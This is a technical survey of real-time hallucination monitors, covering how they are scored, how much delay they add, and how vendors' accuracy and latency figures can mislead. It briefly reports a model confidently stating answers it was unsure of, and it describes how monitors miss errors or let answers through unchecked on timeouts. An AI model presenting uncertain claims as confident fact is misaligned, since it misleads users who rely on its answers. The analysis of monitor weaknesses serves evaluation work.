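# Real-time hallucination monitors for language and vision models: added delay and measured error reduction

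## What counts as a hallucination and how a monitor is scored

A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the document or image given to the model. Fiction does not count because it is not presented as fact. Language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, invent dates, quotations and court cases. Models that describe images mention objects that are not in the picture. Object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around things in a camera frame, sometimes draw a box where there is no object.

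A hallucination monitor, or checker, scores the output of the deployed model (the generator) during generation or just before a user sees it. A separate rule acts on the score, for instance by attaching a warning or withholding the answer. The error reduction and added delay reported for a monitor both depend on what the evaluator chose to count.

### Three kinds of error

The easiest errors to check are those that contradict information the model has been given. *Token-Level Truth*, an article by developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models, gives an invented example. A user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a look-up tool, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but then answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. A monitor can catch both errors by comparing the answer with the tool's result, without knowing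 anything else about the tower.

Without the tool result, "1950" is still false, but nothing in the request reveals it. The monitor now needs outside evidence, such as a web search, or indirect evidence from the generator, such as how uncertain it was or whether it gives the same answer when asked again. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that checks against retrieved documents are very sensitive to the quality of those documents, and that checks on the model's uncertainty often miss errors the model makes with high confidence. HaluGate, the monitor that the vLLM article introduces, does not try to detect errors when a factual question arrives with no tool result to compare against. It labels the answer "unverified" and lets it through.

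If the user uploads a photograph of the tower and the model's description mentions a hot-air balloon overhead, that claim can only be checked against the image. An encyclopedia doesn't help, because a balloon may have flown past on another day without appearing in this photograph. False boxes from an object detector, which come with no sentence to check, also have to be checked against the image.

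An answer can fail one of these tests and pass another. If the look-up tool had wrongly returned 1950, the answer "1950" would match its source and pass any document check. A true statement can also fail a document check. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may be true but is not in the source text. Whether that is an error depends on the use. A hospital summarising a patient's record would want such an addition flagged, while someone chatting about novels probably would not. HaluGate assigns a severity of 4 to a phrase that contradicts the source and 2 to a phrase the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it drops the flag if the source turns out to support the phrase.

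The usual technical names for these errors have no consistent meaning. Alansari and Luqman call a contradiction of the source "intrinsic" and an unsupported addition "extrinsic". vLLM uses "extrinsic" for the Eiffel Tower error, which is a contradiction, and "intrinsic" for errors made with no source present. A buyer who reads that a product detects extrinsic hallucinations therefore has to find out which meaning the vendor intends. It is safer to ask whether the monitor checks the answer against a supplied document, facts about the world, or an image. Some researchers also use "faithfulness hallucination" for a model's failure to follow instructions, such as writing a full paragraph when the user asked for one sentence. This fault is not a false statement, and the monitors described here do not check for it.

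### Where a monitor can sit

A request to a language model passes through four stages: the user's prompt arrives, the system may retrieve documents or call tools, the model writes an answer, and the application displays it. A monitor can run between any two stages or while the model writes, and its position limits what it can read and what it can still change.

| Position | What the monitor can read | What it can still affect |
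|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The prompt and any retrieved documents | Whether to run a check, or to retrieve more |
| During generation | The tokens so far and, with access to the generator, its internal activations | The rest of the answer |
| After generation, before display | The whole answer beside the documents or image | Everything the user will see |
| After display | Stored logs | Future answers only |

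HaluGate runs at two of these points. Before generation, a small classifier predicts whether the prompt calls for facts, so that the system can skip checking poems or computer code. HaluGate's developers report 96.4% accuracy for this step on their validation data. After generation, a second model labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported by the tool's result, and a third classifies whether each flagged phrase contradicts that result. Monitors that work during generation often use a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations. A probe requires access to these activations, which customers of commercial models normally do not have.

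Many applications display text as the generator produces it, so a check on the finished answer comes too late to keep an error off the screen unless the operator holds the text back until the check is done.

Reviewing logs afterwards is different from monitoring live answers, even when the software is the same. A log reviewer can take minutes over each answer and use the most expensive judge available, but the user has already read the answer and perhaps acted on it. vLLM's developers suggest also running HaluGate offline on standard question sets and counting its flags to estimate how often a given model hallucinates. The monitor's mistakes carry over into that estimate. If an operator uses the same checker to filter live answers and to measure how many errors remain, the measurement will leave out the errors that the filter missed.

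### Scoring a monitor on 1,000 answers

In a hypothetical example, a generator produces 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain a hallucination. A monitor checks every answer, and human reviewers later determine which flags were correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of answers that are hallucinated before the monitor acts (10% in this table). Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the monitor flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags (90 of 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated (80 of 170, or 47%). People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 53% here. The gap between the two widens as hallucinations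 become rarer.

If the operator withholds every flagged answer, users see 830 answers, 20 of them hallucinated. The residual rate, the share of hallucinations among the answers users see, is 2.4%. Coverage, the share of requests that still receive an answer, is 83%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this monitor as cutting hallucinations by 80% (from 100 to 20) or by 76% (from a rate of 10% to 2.4%), but neither figure reflects the 90 correct answers that were withheld from users.

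All these numbers apply to a single threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. A higher threshold produces fewer flags, so recall and the false-positive rate both fall. HaluGate's token-labelling model has a default threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the operator can change.

Researchers who want to compare monitors without choosing a threshold usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. The measure is convenient, but it does not tell an operator how many users will see a false alarm. The reason is easiest to see with a monitor that gives only two scores, high and low. Counting ties as half, its AUC works out to

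AUC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2.

The monitor in the table would then have an AUC of (1 + 0.8 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.85. A monitor that catches 70% of hallucinations and never flags a correct answer has the same AUC, as does one that catches every hallucination and flags 30% of correct answers. On the 900 correct answers above, these three monitors raise 90, 0 and 270 false alarms, respectively. A hospital might want the third and a shopping site the second, but neither could choose between them by AUC alone. To predict the number of false alarms, an operator needs the false-positive rate at the threshold in use and the number of correct answers the monitor checks.

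The F1 score, another common summary, has a similar defect, because monitors with the same score can make noticeably different errors in use. It combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). vLLM's developers report an F1 of 59% for token labelling on its own, and explain that this method misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong. The monitor in the table also has an F1 of 59%, but it misses only a fifth of hallucinations, and more than half of its flags are wrong.

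### Measuring delay

Time to first token is the wait before a language model shows any text, and time per output token is the average wait for each token after that. A probe that does a little work at every step increases time per output token. A checker that needs the finished answer can greatly increase time to first token, even if it leaves time per output token unchanged, because the operator must hold back the text until the answer is complete. vLLM's developers call their added delay negligible beside the 5 to 30 seconds that a typical answer takes to generate. That is fair for an application that always waits for the complete answer. In one that displays text as it is generated, a user who could previously start reading after half a second would now wait the full 5 to 30 seconds, plus the time for the check.

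Averages hide slow requests, so engineers report percentiles. P50, P95 and P99 are the delays within which 50%, 95% and 99% of requests finish. On a service with a million requests a day, 10,000 take longer than the P99. For HaluGate, vLLM's developers give a P50 of 76 milliseconds and a P99 of 162 milliseconds when the full check runs. Both totals are exact sums of the figures for the four steps (12 + 1 + 45 + 18 for the P50, and 28 + 3 + 89 + 42 for the P99). The P99 of the full check would equal the sum if the same requests were the slowest at every step, but otherwise it would usually be lower, so the 162 milliseconds is better read as a cautious estimate than as a timing of complete requests.

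### Hallucination rates of recent models

How much a monitor can achieve depends on how often the generator is wrong to begin with, and published hallucination rates for a single model can differ ninefold between tests. CodingFleet, a website that compiles benchmark results, lists a rate of 9.3% for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model that OpenAI has since replaced. That figure comes from a test by the company Vectara, in which models summarise a supplied document and a classifier looks for unsupported statements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 12.0% on the same test. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 86% on AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that models must answer from memory.

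The gap comes partly from the questions and partly from how the rates are calculated. As karozieminski points out in a newsletter on the model, the 86% is the share of questions GPT-5.5 answered wrongly, out of those where it did not know the answer and could have said so. The model answered 57% of all the questions correctly, which leaves 43%, and 86% of 43% is about 37%. It therefore gave a false answer to about 37% of all the questions, a figure more comparable with the 9.3%.

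Google's researchers ran the same models through several kinds of test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). The models are now about a year old, and newer ones would surely score differently, but the spread is still useful. The table gives the percentage of answers graded accurate, with margins of error between about 2 and 4 points.

| Model | From a supplied document | About an image | From memory | With web search |
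|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor when answering from memory and 20 points higher with search, but 5 points lower at sticking to a supplied document. A company that upgraded because of the headline score and used the model to summarise contracts might have ended up with more errors. Subtracting these scores from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because a model can lose points by declining to answer.

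How often a model declines to answer matters a good deal to its score. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without documents, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. A confident tone is also not a reliable sign of knowledge. When Anthropic tested another of its models, Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

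The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. According to the news site Aigazine's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (the safety report that accompanies the model), 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are compatible, because if each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight claims has about a 6% chance of containing a mistake.

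Laboratories also choose hard questions on purpose. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, published in September, OpenAI (2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that it expects absolute error rates on this test to be much higher than in ordinary use.

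News coverage tends to omit that warning. In *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, Blake (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Terra, at a low reasoning setting, had an error rate of 16.7% on an internal OpenAI benchmark, down from 53.6%. Blake called the lower figure "the floor, not the ceiling" for live use, but did not name the benchmark. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, lists only one hallucination test, the one built from conversations that users had flagged. If the figures come from that test, which seems likely, the error rate in ordinary use should be well below 16.7%, not above it, as Blake implies.

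## How much delay a checker adds

The delay a monitor adds depends on how long each check takes, how many checks an answer needs, and whether the generator has to wait for them. A half-second check can delay an answer by half a second or eight seconds, depending on when the operator runs it.

### Three ways to schedule the checks

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives timing formulas for a filter that reads an answer piece by piece. The filter looks for harmful content, so its detection scores are weak evidence of how well a checker would catch hallucinations, but the formulas hold for any checker. A hallucination checker that must also read a source document will probably need more time per check.

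SentGuard splits an answer into chunks at punctuation marks, commas included. Suppose an answer has N tokens in M chunks, the generator writes v tokens per second, and one check takes D seconds. Without a monitor, the answer takes N/v seconds to write. With one, the total depends on the schedule:

- One check at the end: N/v + D
- A pause for a check after every chunk: N/v + MD
- Checks in parallel with generation: N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

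Under the parallel schedule, the checker reads each chunk while the generator writes the next. An average chunk takes (N/M)/v seconds to write, so Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next chunk. If the check is faster, Δ is zero and the first M − 1 checks add no delay. The last check always adds its full D because no writing remains to overlap with it.

The answers that Yu and colleagues used averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a SentGuard check took 36 milliseconds on average. A generator that writes 50 tokens per second takes 3.2 seconds to write such an answer and 0.2 seconds to write each 10-token chunk. The table compares SentGuard's 36-millisecond check with a slower judge's 500-millisecond check. All times are in seconds and exclude the time the generator spends reading the prompt.

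| Schedule | Total, 36 ms check | Total, 500 ms check | First text, 36 ms check | First text, 500 ms check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One check at the end, answer held back | 3.24 | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.70 |
| Pause after every chunk | 3.78 | 11.20 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| In parallel | 3.24 | 8.20 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

SentGuard finishes each check long before the next chunk is ready, so parallel checking adds only the 36 milliseconds that the last check takes. The slower judge takes 0.3 seconds longer to check each chunk than the next chunk takes to generate. Fifteen of these delays plus the final 0.5-second check add 5 seconds (15 × 0.3 + 0.5).

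Whether a checker keeps up depends on the generator's speed. With 10-token chunks, the 500-millisecond judge falls behind any generator faster than 20 tokens per second, while SentGuard can keep pace up to about 278 tokens per second. Yu and colleagues replayed stored answers at simulated speeds and calculated the delays from an average check time, rather than timing a live service. They found that the parallel schedule added 36 milliseconds at every speed from 20 to 160 tokens per second, and they report 102.5 milliseconds at 320. Their own formula gives about 107 at that speed, a harmless difference. Multiplying the overrun by 14 instead of 15 gives the printed figure.

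Averages also hide short backlogs. SentGuard splits text at commas, so a list such as "tin, zinc, lead" produces chunks of perhaps two tokens each. At 160 tokens per second, the generator writes each chunk in about 13 milliseconds, and the checker falls behind until a longer clause lets it catch up.

An operator with a slow judge can shorten the total time by using longer chunks. Each check finishes while the next chunk is being generated, as long as every chunk has at least v × D tokens (generation speed times check time), or 25 tokens for the 500-millisecond judge. Splitting the same answer into five chunks of 32 tokens cuts the total from 8.2 seconds to 3.7. However, the first text appears after 1.14 seconds instead of 0.7, and the user loses more text at once when a chunk is flagged.

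Half a second is a realistic delay for a current judge. An ordinary LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct or supported, takes time to write out its verdict and often its reasons. A decision model instead takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option. It writes no text, so there are no output tokens to wait for (Bennett, 2026, *Decision model benchmark*). TypeSafe released the first widely noticed decision model, Jev, in September 2026, and about ten other companies followed within weeks. Waehner (2026), in *How System One Models Like Jev Change Enterprise AI Architecture*, puts Jev's response time at "a few hundred milliseconds". Bennett tested eight decision models on hallucination detection and two other tasks. The leading models were close in accuracy but differed in latency, so a buyer can reasonably choose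 among them by speed.

A quoted check time may not cover the checker's full output. SentGuard writes up to 64 tokens, with the verdict first and the evidence for it after, so that the system can act before the explanation is complete. The quoted 36 milliseconds probably cover only the verdict, since a 4-billion-parameter model could hardly write 64 tokens that fast.

### The wait before any text appears

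A single check at the end adds 36 milliseconds, about 1% of a 3.2-second answer. But if the operator holds the answer back until the check is done, the user waits 3.24 seconds to see any text instead of 0.02. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a guide to checking text as it streams, describes time to first token as critical to how fast an application feels.

The generator spends nearly all of the 3.24 seconds writing, so a faster checker would hardly shorten the wait. At the same speed, a 1,600-token report would stay hidden for 32 seconds. Yu and colleagues measure only the total time, so they report the same added delay, 36 milliseconds, for the final check and the parallel schedule, but the parallel schedule is far better for someone reading a chat window.

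The total time can also overstate the delay a reader notices. Running the 500-millisecond judge in parallel increases the total time from 3.2 seconds to 8.2, but after the first 0.7 seconds the user receives 10 tokens every half-second, or roughly 15 English words per second. Most people read about four or five words per second, so someone reading along would barely notice the slower pace. A program that needs the complete answer before it can act, such as an AI agent waiting to call a tool, has to wait the full 8.2 seconds.

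### Checking every token

Some monitors check after every token. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, describe StreamGuard, another filter for harmful content, which estimates after each token how likely the rest of the answer is to turn harmful. It runs beside the generator while the user sees the text arrive. To judge whether such a filter keeps up, they use a decision ratio:

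decision ratio = time per check / generator's average time per token

If the ratio of checking time to time per token is below 1, the checker finishes checking the text so far before the next token is due, and the system can stop that token. If the ratio is between 1 and 2, the system outputs about one more token before the check finishes. In general, the number of extra tokens is the ratio rounded up, minus one, so a ratio of 3.2 means three extra tokens.

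This is the condition for a hidden check (Δ = 0) when each chunk is one token. With a generator that produces 50 tokens per second, SentGuard's 36-millisecond check would have a ratio of 1.8 if it ran on every token. Running once per 10 tokens, it uses 18% of the available time.

Kavumba and colleagues timed filters of several sizes on NVIDIA H100 graphics processors (GPUs) and averaged the times over 100 runs. They compared the filters with two versions of Meta's Llama 3, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each filter's name ends with its size in billions of parameters.

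| Filter | Time per check | Ratio, 8B generator (9.8 ms per token) | Ratio, 70B generator (99.2 ms per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-StreamGuard-0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| Llama3-StreamGuard-1B | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| Llama3-StreamGuard-3B | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| Llama3-StreamGuard-8B | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

All the ratios are below 1, but the token that triggers a flag is already on the screen, so the filter can stop only what comes after it. In their tests of streamed answers, Kavumba and colleagues also required two flags in a row before counting an answer as unsafe, which lets at least one more token through. The ratio also doesn't show how many tokens of a bad answer appear before the filter first reacts, which depends on how well it detects problems.

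The ratio is also an average. The 8B filter takes only 0.3 milliseconds less per token than the 8B generator, so any check that runs slightly long will be late. Kavumba and colleagues used a basic set-up and note that specialised serving software could speed up both models. If it cut the generator's time per token by 20% and left the filter's unchanged, the ratio would rise from 0.969 to 1.21 and the filter would fall behind. Running both models on the same GPU could also slow them down, because they would compete for it.

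### Checking only some requests

An operator can save time by putting a cheap classifier, or gate, in front of an expensive check. If the gate takes G seconds and passes on a share p of requests to a check that takes D seconds, then

expected delay = G + pD.

HaluGate, the vLLM monitor, has a gate that takes about 12 milliseconds to determine whether a prompt calls for facts. Its remaining steps take about 64 milliseconds at the median. If these times are fixed and 40% of prompts call for facts, the average delay is 12 + 0.4 × 64 = 37.6 milliseconds, compared with 64 if every answer skipped the gate and got the full check. The gate saves time on average when the share of prompts it passes on (p) is below 1 − G/D, where G is the gate's delay and D is the delay of the full check. That threshold is 81% here, and it would be 97.6% if the same gate were placed before a 500-millisecond judge.

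The average delay in this example is 37.6 milliseconds, but 60% of users wait 12 milliseconds and 40% wait 76, so the median is 12 and the P95 is 76. Gating lowers the average delay and the computing bill, but requests that need checking take slightly longer than they would without the gate. The operator can avoid this extra delay by running the gate while the generator writes, since the gate needs only the prompt.

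When the gate wrongly skips a request, any hallucination in the response goes unchecked, which lowers recall. If the gate sends the checker 95% of the requests that lead to hallucinations, and the checker catches 80% of those, together they catch 76%. vLLM's developers trained their gate to check trivia and other factual questions and to skip story prompts, programming tasks and opinion questions. A request for a short story with accurate dates about the Apollo landings is hard to sort because it has features of both groups. The share p also varies between applications, so operators should measure it on their own traffic rather than rely on someone else's average.

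### How delay figures mislead

The average delays of separate steps can be added to get the average total delay, but percentiles like HaluGate's can't be added this way. Suppose a monitor has two steps, each of which takes 10 milliseconds on 98% of requests and 100 on the other 2%, independently of the other step. Each step has a P99 of 100 milliseconds, and adding these gives 200. But only 0.04% of requests are slow at both steps, so the monitor's true P99 is 110 milliseconds.

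Adding the two P99s can also give too low a figure. If 0.8% of requests are slow at each step, both steps have a P99 of 10 milliseconds, and the sum is 20. But about 1.6% of requests are slow at one step or the other, so the true P99 is again 110. The only safe way to get the figure is to time whole requests with the monitor on and off. Akto's *How much latency do runtime AI guardrails add?*, a guide from a security vendor, recommends this for checks on an agent's tool calls.

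Delays are also more likely when one answer needs many checks. If 1% of checks are slow, an answer with 16 checks has about a 15% chance of including a slow one, and a session with 100 checks has a 63% chance. NVIDIA (2026) expects that thorough security monitoring of an AI agent would take tens or hundreds of decisions per session. At 300 milliseconds each, 100 decisions in a row would add 30 seconds.

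This makes consistency nearly as important as speed. When NVIDIA ran a decision model on its new Groq 3 LPX hardware, the median delay fell 11-fold and the 95th-percentile delay (P95) fell 26-fold. NVIDIA also states that the P95 on the new hardware stays within 2% of the median, which implies that it was about 2.4 times the median on the older hardware. These are NVIDIA's own figures for security checks, but they show how much a comparison of medians can leave out.

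Tests that send one request at a time also leave out queueing delay. In live use, checks arrive at irregular intervals, and some have to wait for earlier ones to finish. If a checker handles one check at a time and each takes exactly 36 milliseconds, standard queueing theory (for random arrivals) gives an average total delay of 54 milliseconds when the checker is busy half the time and 198 milliseconds when it is busy 90% of the time. Real servers process several requests together, so long queueing delays still occur, but at a higher load. Akto warns that queues delay the slowest requests well before the median delay rises, and advises repeating the test at normal and peak load.

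SentGuard's parallel schedule is especially vulnerable to queueing delays. It runs 16 checks per answer instead of one final check, so it needs far more checking capacity to keep the added delay at the same 36 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues' formulas have no term for this.

A buyer should also ask what happens when a check times out, because some systems then let the answer through unchecked. Their reported P99 delay can be excellent because the timeout cuts off the slowest checks, and they will skip the most checks when the service is busiest.

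A fixed delay is a smaller percentage of the generation time when the generator is slow, so a vendor can report a low overhead by testing with a slow model. Pausing for SentGuard after every chunk adds 576 milliseconds to a 160-token answer, however fast the generator is. That is 7% of the generation time at 20 tokens per second and 115% at 320. Kavumba and colleagues' largest filter takes about 97% as long as the 8B generator takes to produce one token, but less than 10% as long as the 70B generator takes.

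The reported slowdown also depends on the measure. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a test of checks for harmful content, attempts to bypass the rules, and off-topic requests on 215 conversations with a company chatbot. All three together raised the average delay from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds, an increase of about half a second, or 58%. Throughput fell by only 13%, from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second per interaction. If throughput were answer length divided by delay, and answers stayed the same length, it would have fallen by 37%, so either NVIDIA calculates throughput differently or the answers changed. An AI-generated summary at the top of the page attributes the half-second to the first layer of checks alone, but NVIDIA's table shows that layer added 0.38 seconds.

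Sometimes the reported unit is wrong. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, a comparison of checkers from several companies, lists delays of 4.2651, 0.6898, 0.5270 and 0.5537 milliseconds for four hallucination checkers, but these figures are almost certainly in seconds. Guardrails AI reports average delays of 0.0066, 0.1498 and 0.0615 seconds for a different kind of check, and the chart on the index's front page shows delay in seconds. Another page of the index lists Claude 3 Haiku, a language model that customers use over the internet, at 1.8267 milliseconds, too short for a model of that kind to read a prompt and reply. Even the smallest filter in Kavumba and colleagues' test needed 2.4 milliseconds on a fast GPU.

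The mistake matters most for Guardrails AI's own ProvenanceLLM, the checker that scored highest in the index's hallucination test. A delay of 4.27 milliseconds would barely change the 3.2-second answer time in the earlier example, but if the figure is really 4.27 seconds, a final check would bring the total to about 7.5 seconds.

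## Checking an answer against source documents

If an answer should agree with a particular text, such as a retrieved document, a tool's result or a company policy, a checker can compare the two. Small specialised models do this in about a tenth of a second. Checkers that first search a document collection, or that translate the answer into formal logic, take several seconds and sometimes minutes.

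### Labelling each token

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes an open-source checker of the same name that labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. The checker uses an encoder, a type of language model that reads a whole text at once and returns scores instead of writing more text. It joins the source, question and answer into one input, and the encoder gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. The checker then groups neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into one flagged phrase.

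Kovács and Recski trained the encoder on RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 responses that six language models wrote from search results, business records and news articles. Human annotators had marked the unsupported words in these responses. In one case, the source says the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data, but the model wrote "highest 75%", and the annotators marked only that phrase.

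The larger LettuceDetect model (396 million parameters) has an F1 of 79% for deciding whether an answer in RAGTruth's test set contains any hallucination, with a recall of 78% and a precision of 80%. Its F1 is 89% for texts written from business records, 70% for answers to questions and 60% for news summaries, where it misses 44% of the summaries that contain hallucinations. It is less accurate at finding the exact hallucinated words, with an F1 of 59%, a recall of 54% and a precision of 65% when scored on how much the text it flags overlaps the text annotated as hallucinated.

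In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) timed the checker on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. On inputs averaging about 800 tokens, the smaller model (150 million parameters) took 53 milliseconds per answer and the larger one took 81.

The answers in RAGTruth come from six models that all date from 2023, and the weaker ones raise the checker's overall scores. When Rathmayr and colleagues split the results by model, the larger LettuceDetect model had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.89 on the four open models, but only 0.77 on GPT-4 and 0.73 on GPT-3.5. The open models hallucinated in 38% to 56% of their responses and GPT-4 in 9.3%. LettuceDetect's overall figures imply a false-positive rate of about 10%. At that rate, and with recall unchanged, the lower prevalence alone would make precision on GPT-4's answers 44% instead of 80%. An operator who uses the checker on a current model's answers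 should probably expect results closer to those for GPT-4 than to the 79% headline figure.

### Testing whether the source entails a claim

An entailment model classifies whether a source entails a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. For the source "The Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889" and the claim "built in 1950", the correct label is "contradicts". The claim has to be a meaningful phrase, since a bare "1950" is neither true nor false. A long answer therefore has to be split into claims, and more claims require more computation.

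Some entailment checkers return a single score for how well the source supports the text. One of these, MiniCheck, had an AUC of 0.66 on the RAGTruth test answers, compared with 0.86 for the larger LettuceDetect model. Rathmayr and colleagues apparently gave MiniCheck each answer whole, which may have lowered its AUC. LettuceDetect also had an advantage because it was trained on answers from the same collection.

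### HaluGate, step by step

HaluGate, the vLLM monitor, combines token labelling with entailment. The article *Token-Level Truth* introduced it in 2025, according to *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), a later paper from the same project. The table shows how the pipeline processes the article's invented answer about the Eiffel Tower.

| Step | What happens to the answer | P50 |
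|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | Sorts the question as one that calls for facts | 12 ms |
| Extraction | Takes the dates and height from the tool's result as the source | 1 ms |
| Token labeller | Flags "1950" and "500 meters" | 45 ms |
| Entailment model | Finds that the source contradicts both phrases | 18 ms |
| Total | Adds warnings, or blocks the answer if the operator prefers | 76 ms |

The 76-millisecond total is an estimate because it is the sum of four medians. The actual time depends on how many phrases the labeller flags, since the entailment model runs once for each. If the 18 milliseconds covers one phrase, checking two in turn would bring the total to 94 milliseconds. An answer with no flagged phrases takes 58 milliseconds.

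The length of the source affects the delay more. vLLM's developers report that token labelling takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 with 16,000. They describe the growth as linear, and a straight line through these two points starts at 45 milliseconds and rises by 20 for every 1,000 tokens. The headline figure of 45 milliseconds therefore fits only a very short source, such as a tool's reply with a few facts. If the other steps took the same time as before, the whole check would take about 156 milliseconds at 4,000 tokens and 396 at 16,000.

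vLLM's developers also say that HaluGate needs no GPU. Its 45 milliseconds is less than the 53 that Rathmayr and colleagues measured for a labeller of the same size on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The inputs may have differed in length, but an operator should time HaluGate on the intended machines before relying on the figure.

vLLM's developers report an F1 of 59% for the token labeller alone. This matches LettuceDetect's score for finding the exact hallucinated words, so it probably measures detection of hallucinated text rather than hallucinated answers. For an operator who plans to withhold whole answers, the 79% is more relevant, because a checker that finds one of two false phrases has still caught the answer. However, the 59% matches the score of the larger LettuceDetect model, while HaluGate's labeller is the smaller size, for which Kovács and Recski report 55%. HaluGate's default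 threshold is also higher than LettuceDetect's (0.8 versus 0.5), which lowers recall.

The entailment model can only remove flags, so it can't recover anything the labeller missed. Even if it deleted every wrong flag and kept every right one, recall would stay at 54% and F1 would rise only to 70%. In practice, it will also delete some correct flags. vLLM's developers give no F1 for the two steps together. They tried a single model that labels each token with an error type, but its F1 was only 21.7%, so they use a separate model to classify errors by type.

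vLLM's developers also credit the prompt classifier with a 72.2% efficiency gain on traffic in which about 35% of queries are non-factual. Skipping 35% of the checks can't save more than 35% of the checking time, and the classifier itself takes 12 milliseconds on every request. With their own timings, the saving is 16% for a short source, 27% for 4,000 tokens and 32% for 16,000. A saving of 72.2% would require the system to skip at least 72.2% of requests. That could happen if more than half of the factual questions arrived with no tool result to check against, but the system can see that a tool result is missing without any classifier.

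### Newer document checkers

Rathmayr and colleagues add a second check to the token labeller. A separate language model, which they call the observer, reads the source, question and answer without generating text, and a probe on the observer's activations estimates whether the answer is supported. The method needs only the generator's text, so it also works for commercial models.

With a 3-billion-parameter observer, the method took 60 milliseconds and had an AUC of 0.88 on RAGTruth. Averaging its score with LettuceDetect's raised the AUC to 0.915, and switching to a 14-billion-parameter observer raised it to 0.924. If the two methods run at the same time on separate GPUs, they should take as long as the slower one, which is 81 milliseconds with the small observer and 198 with the large one. In a trial on two GPUs in one machine, they took a third longer.

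The default threshold of 0.5 works less well on answers from better generators. At that threshold, the probe on the 14-billion-parameter observer had an F1 of 76% on all of RAGTruth. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose hallucination rates are near 10%, its F1 was about 40%. An operator would have to choose a new threshold using labelled examples of the deployed model's answers.

Computer code is a harder test because a correct answer often contains lines that appear nowhere in the source. For *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) took real fixes to software projects and had a language model insert small errors, such as a call to a function that does not exist. The larger LettuceDetect model had an F1 of 17% for locating these errors. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model used as an LLM judge, scored no higher than 22%, mostly because it flagged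 correct new code as unsupported. A larger version of MiniCheck had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% for identifying answers with errors. Since half the answers contained errors, it must have flagged nearly every answer, including the correct ones.

Their new checker, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, reached 60% on the same test. It accepts inputs of up to 32,768 tokens, eight times the limit Kovács and Recski used, and writes out each unsupported phrase with its type of error. The delay figures for the original LettuceDetect do not apply to it because writing out phrases takes longer than labelling them, and Kovács and colleagues publish no timings for the new checker.

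The new checker's results also depend heavily on where the errors come from. Its F1 for locating errors was 87% when a language model had inserted them into answers about software manuals, but only 57% for the naturally occurring errors in RAGTruth. The original checker scored slightly higher on RAGTruth, at 59%, although the new one is somewhat better at deciding whether an answer contains any error (82% against 79%). There is therefore little reason to switch for documents in ordinary prose unless the sources are long. The choice may also depend on language. The new checker's training data covers 14 languages, while *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic to the seven that the original framework supports.

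### An LLM judge that searches for evidence

An LLM judge can use the same inputs as a token labeller. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) shows a simple version in which the judge receives the relevant help article and scores each sentence of a support agent's reply 0 or 1 for accuracy, relevance and policy compliance. This assumes the operator already knows which article is relevant.

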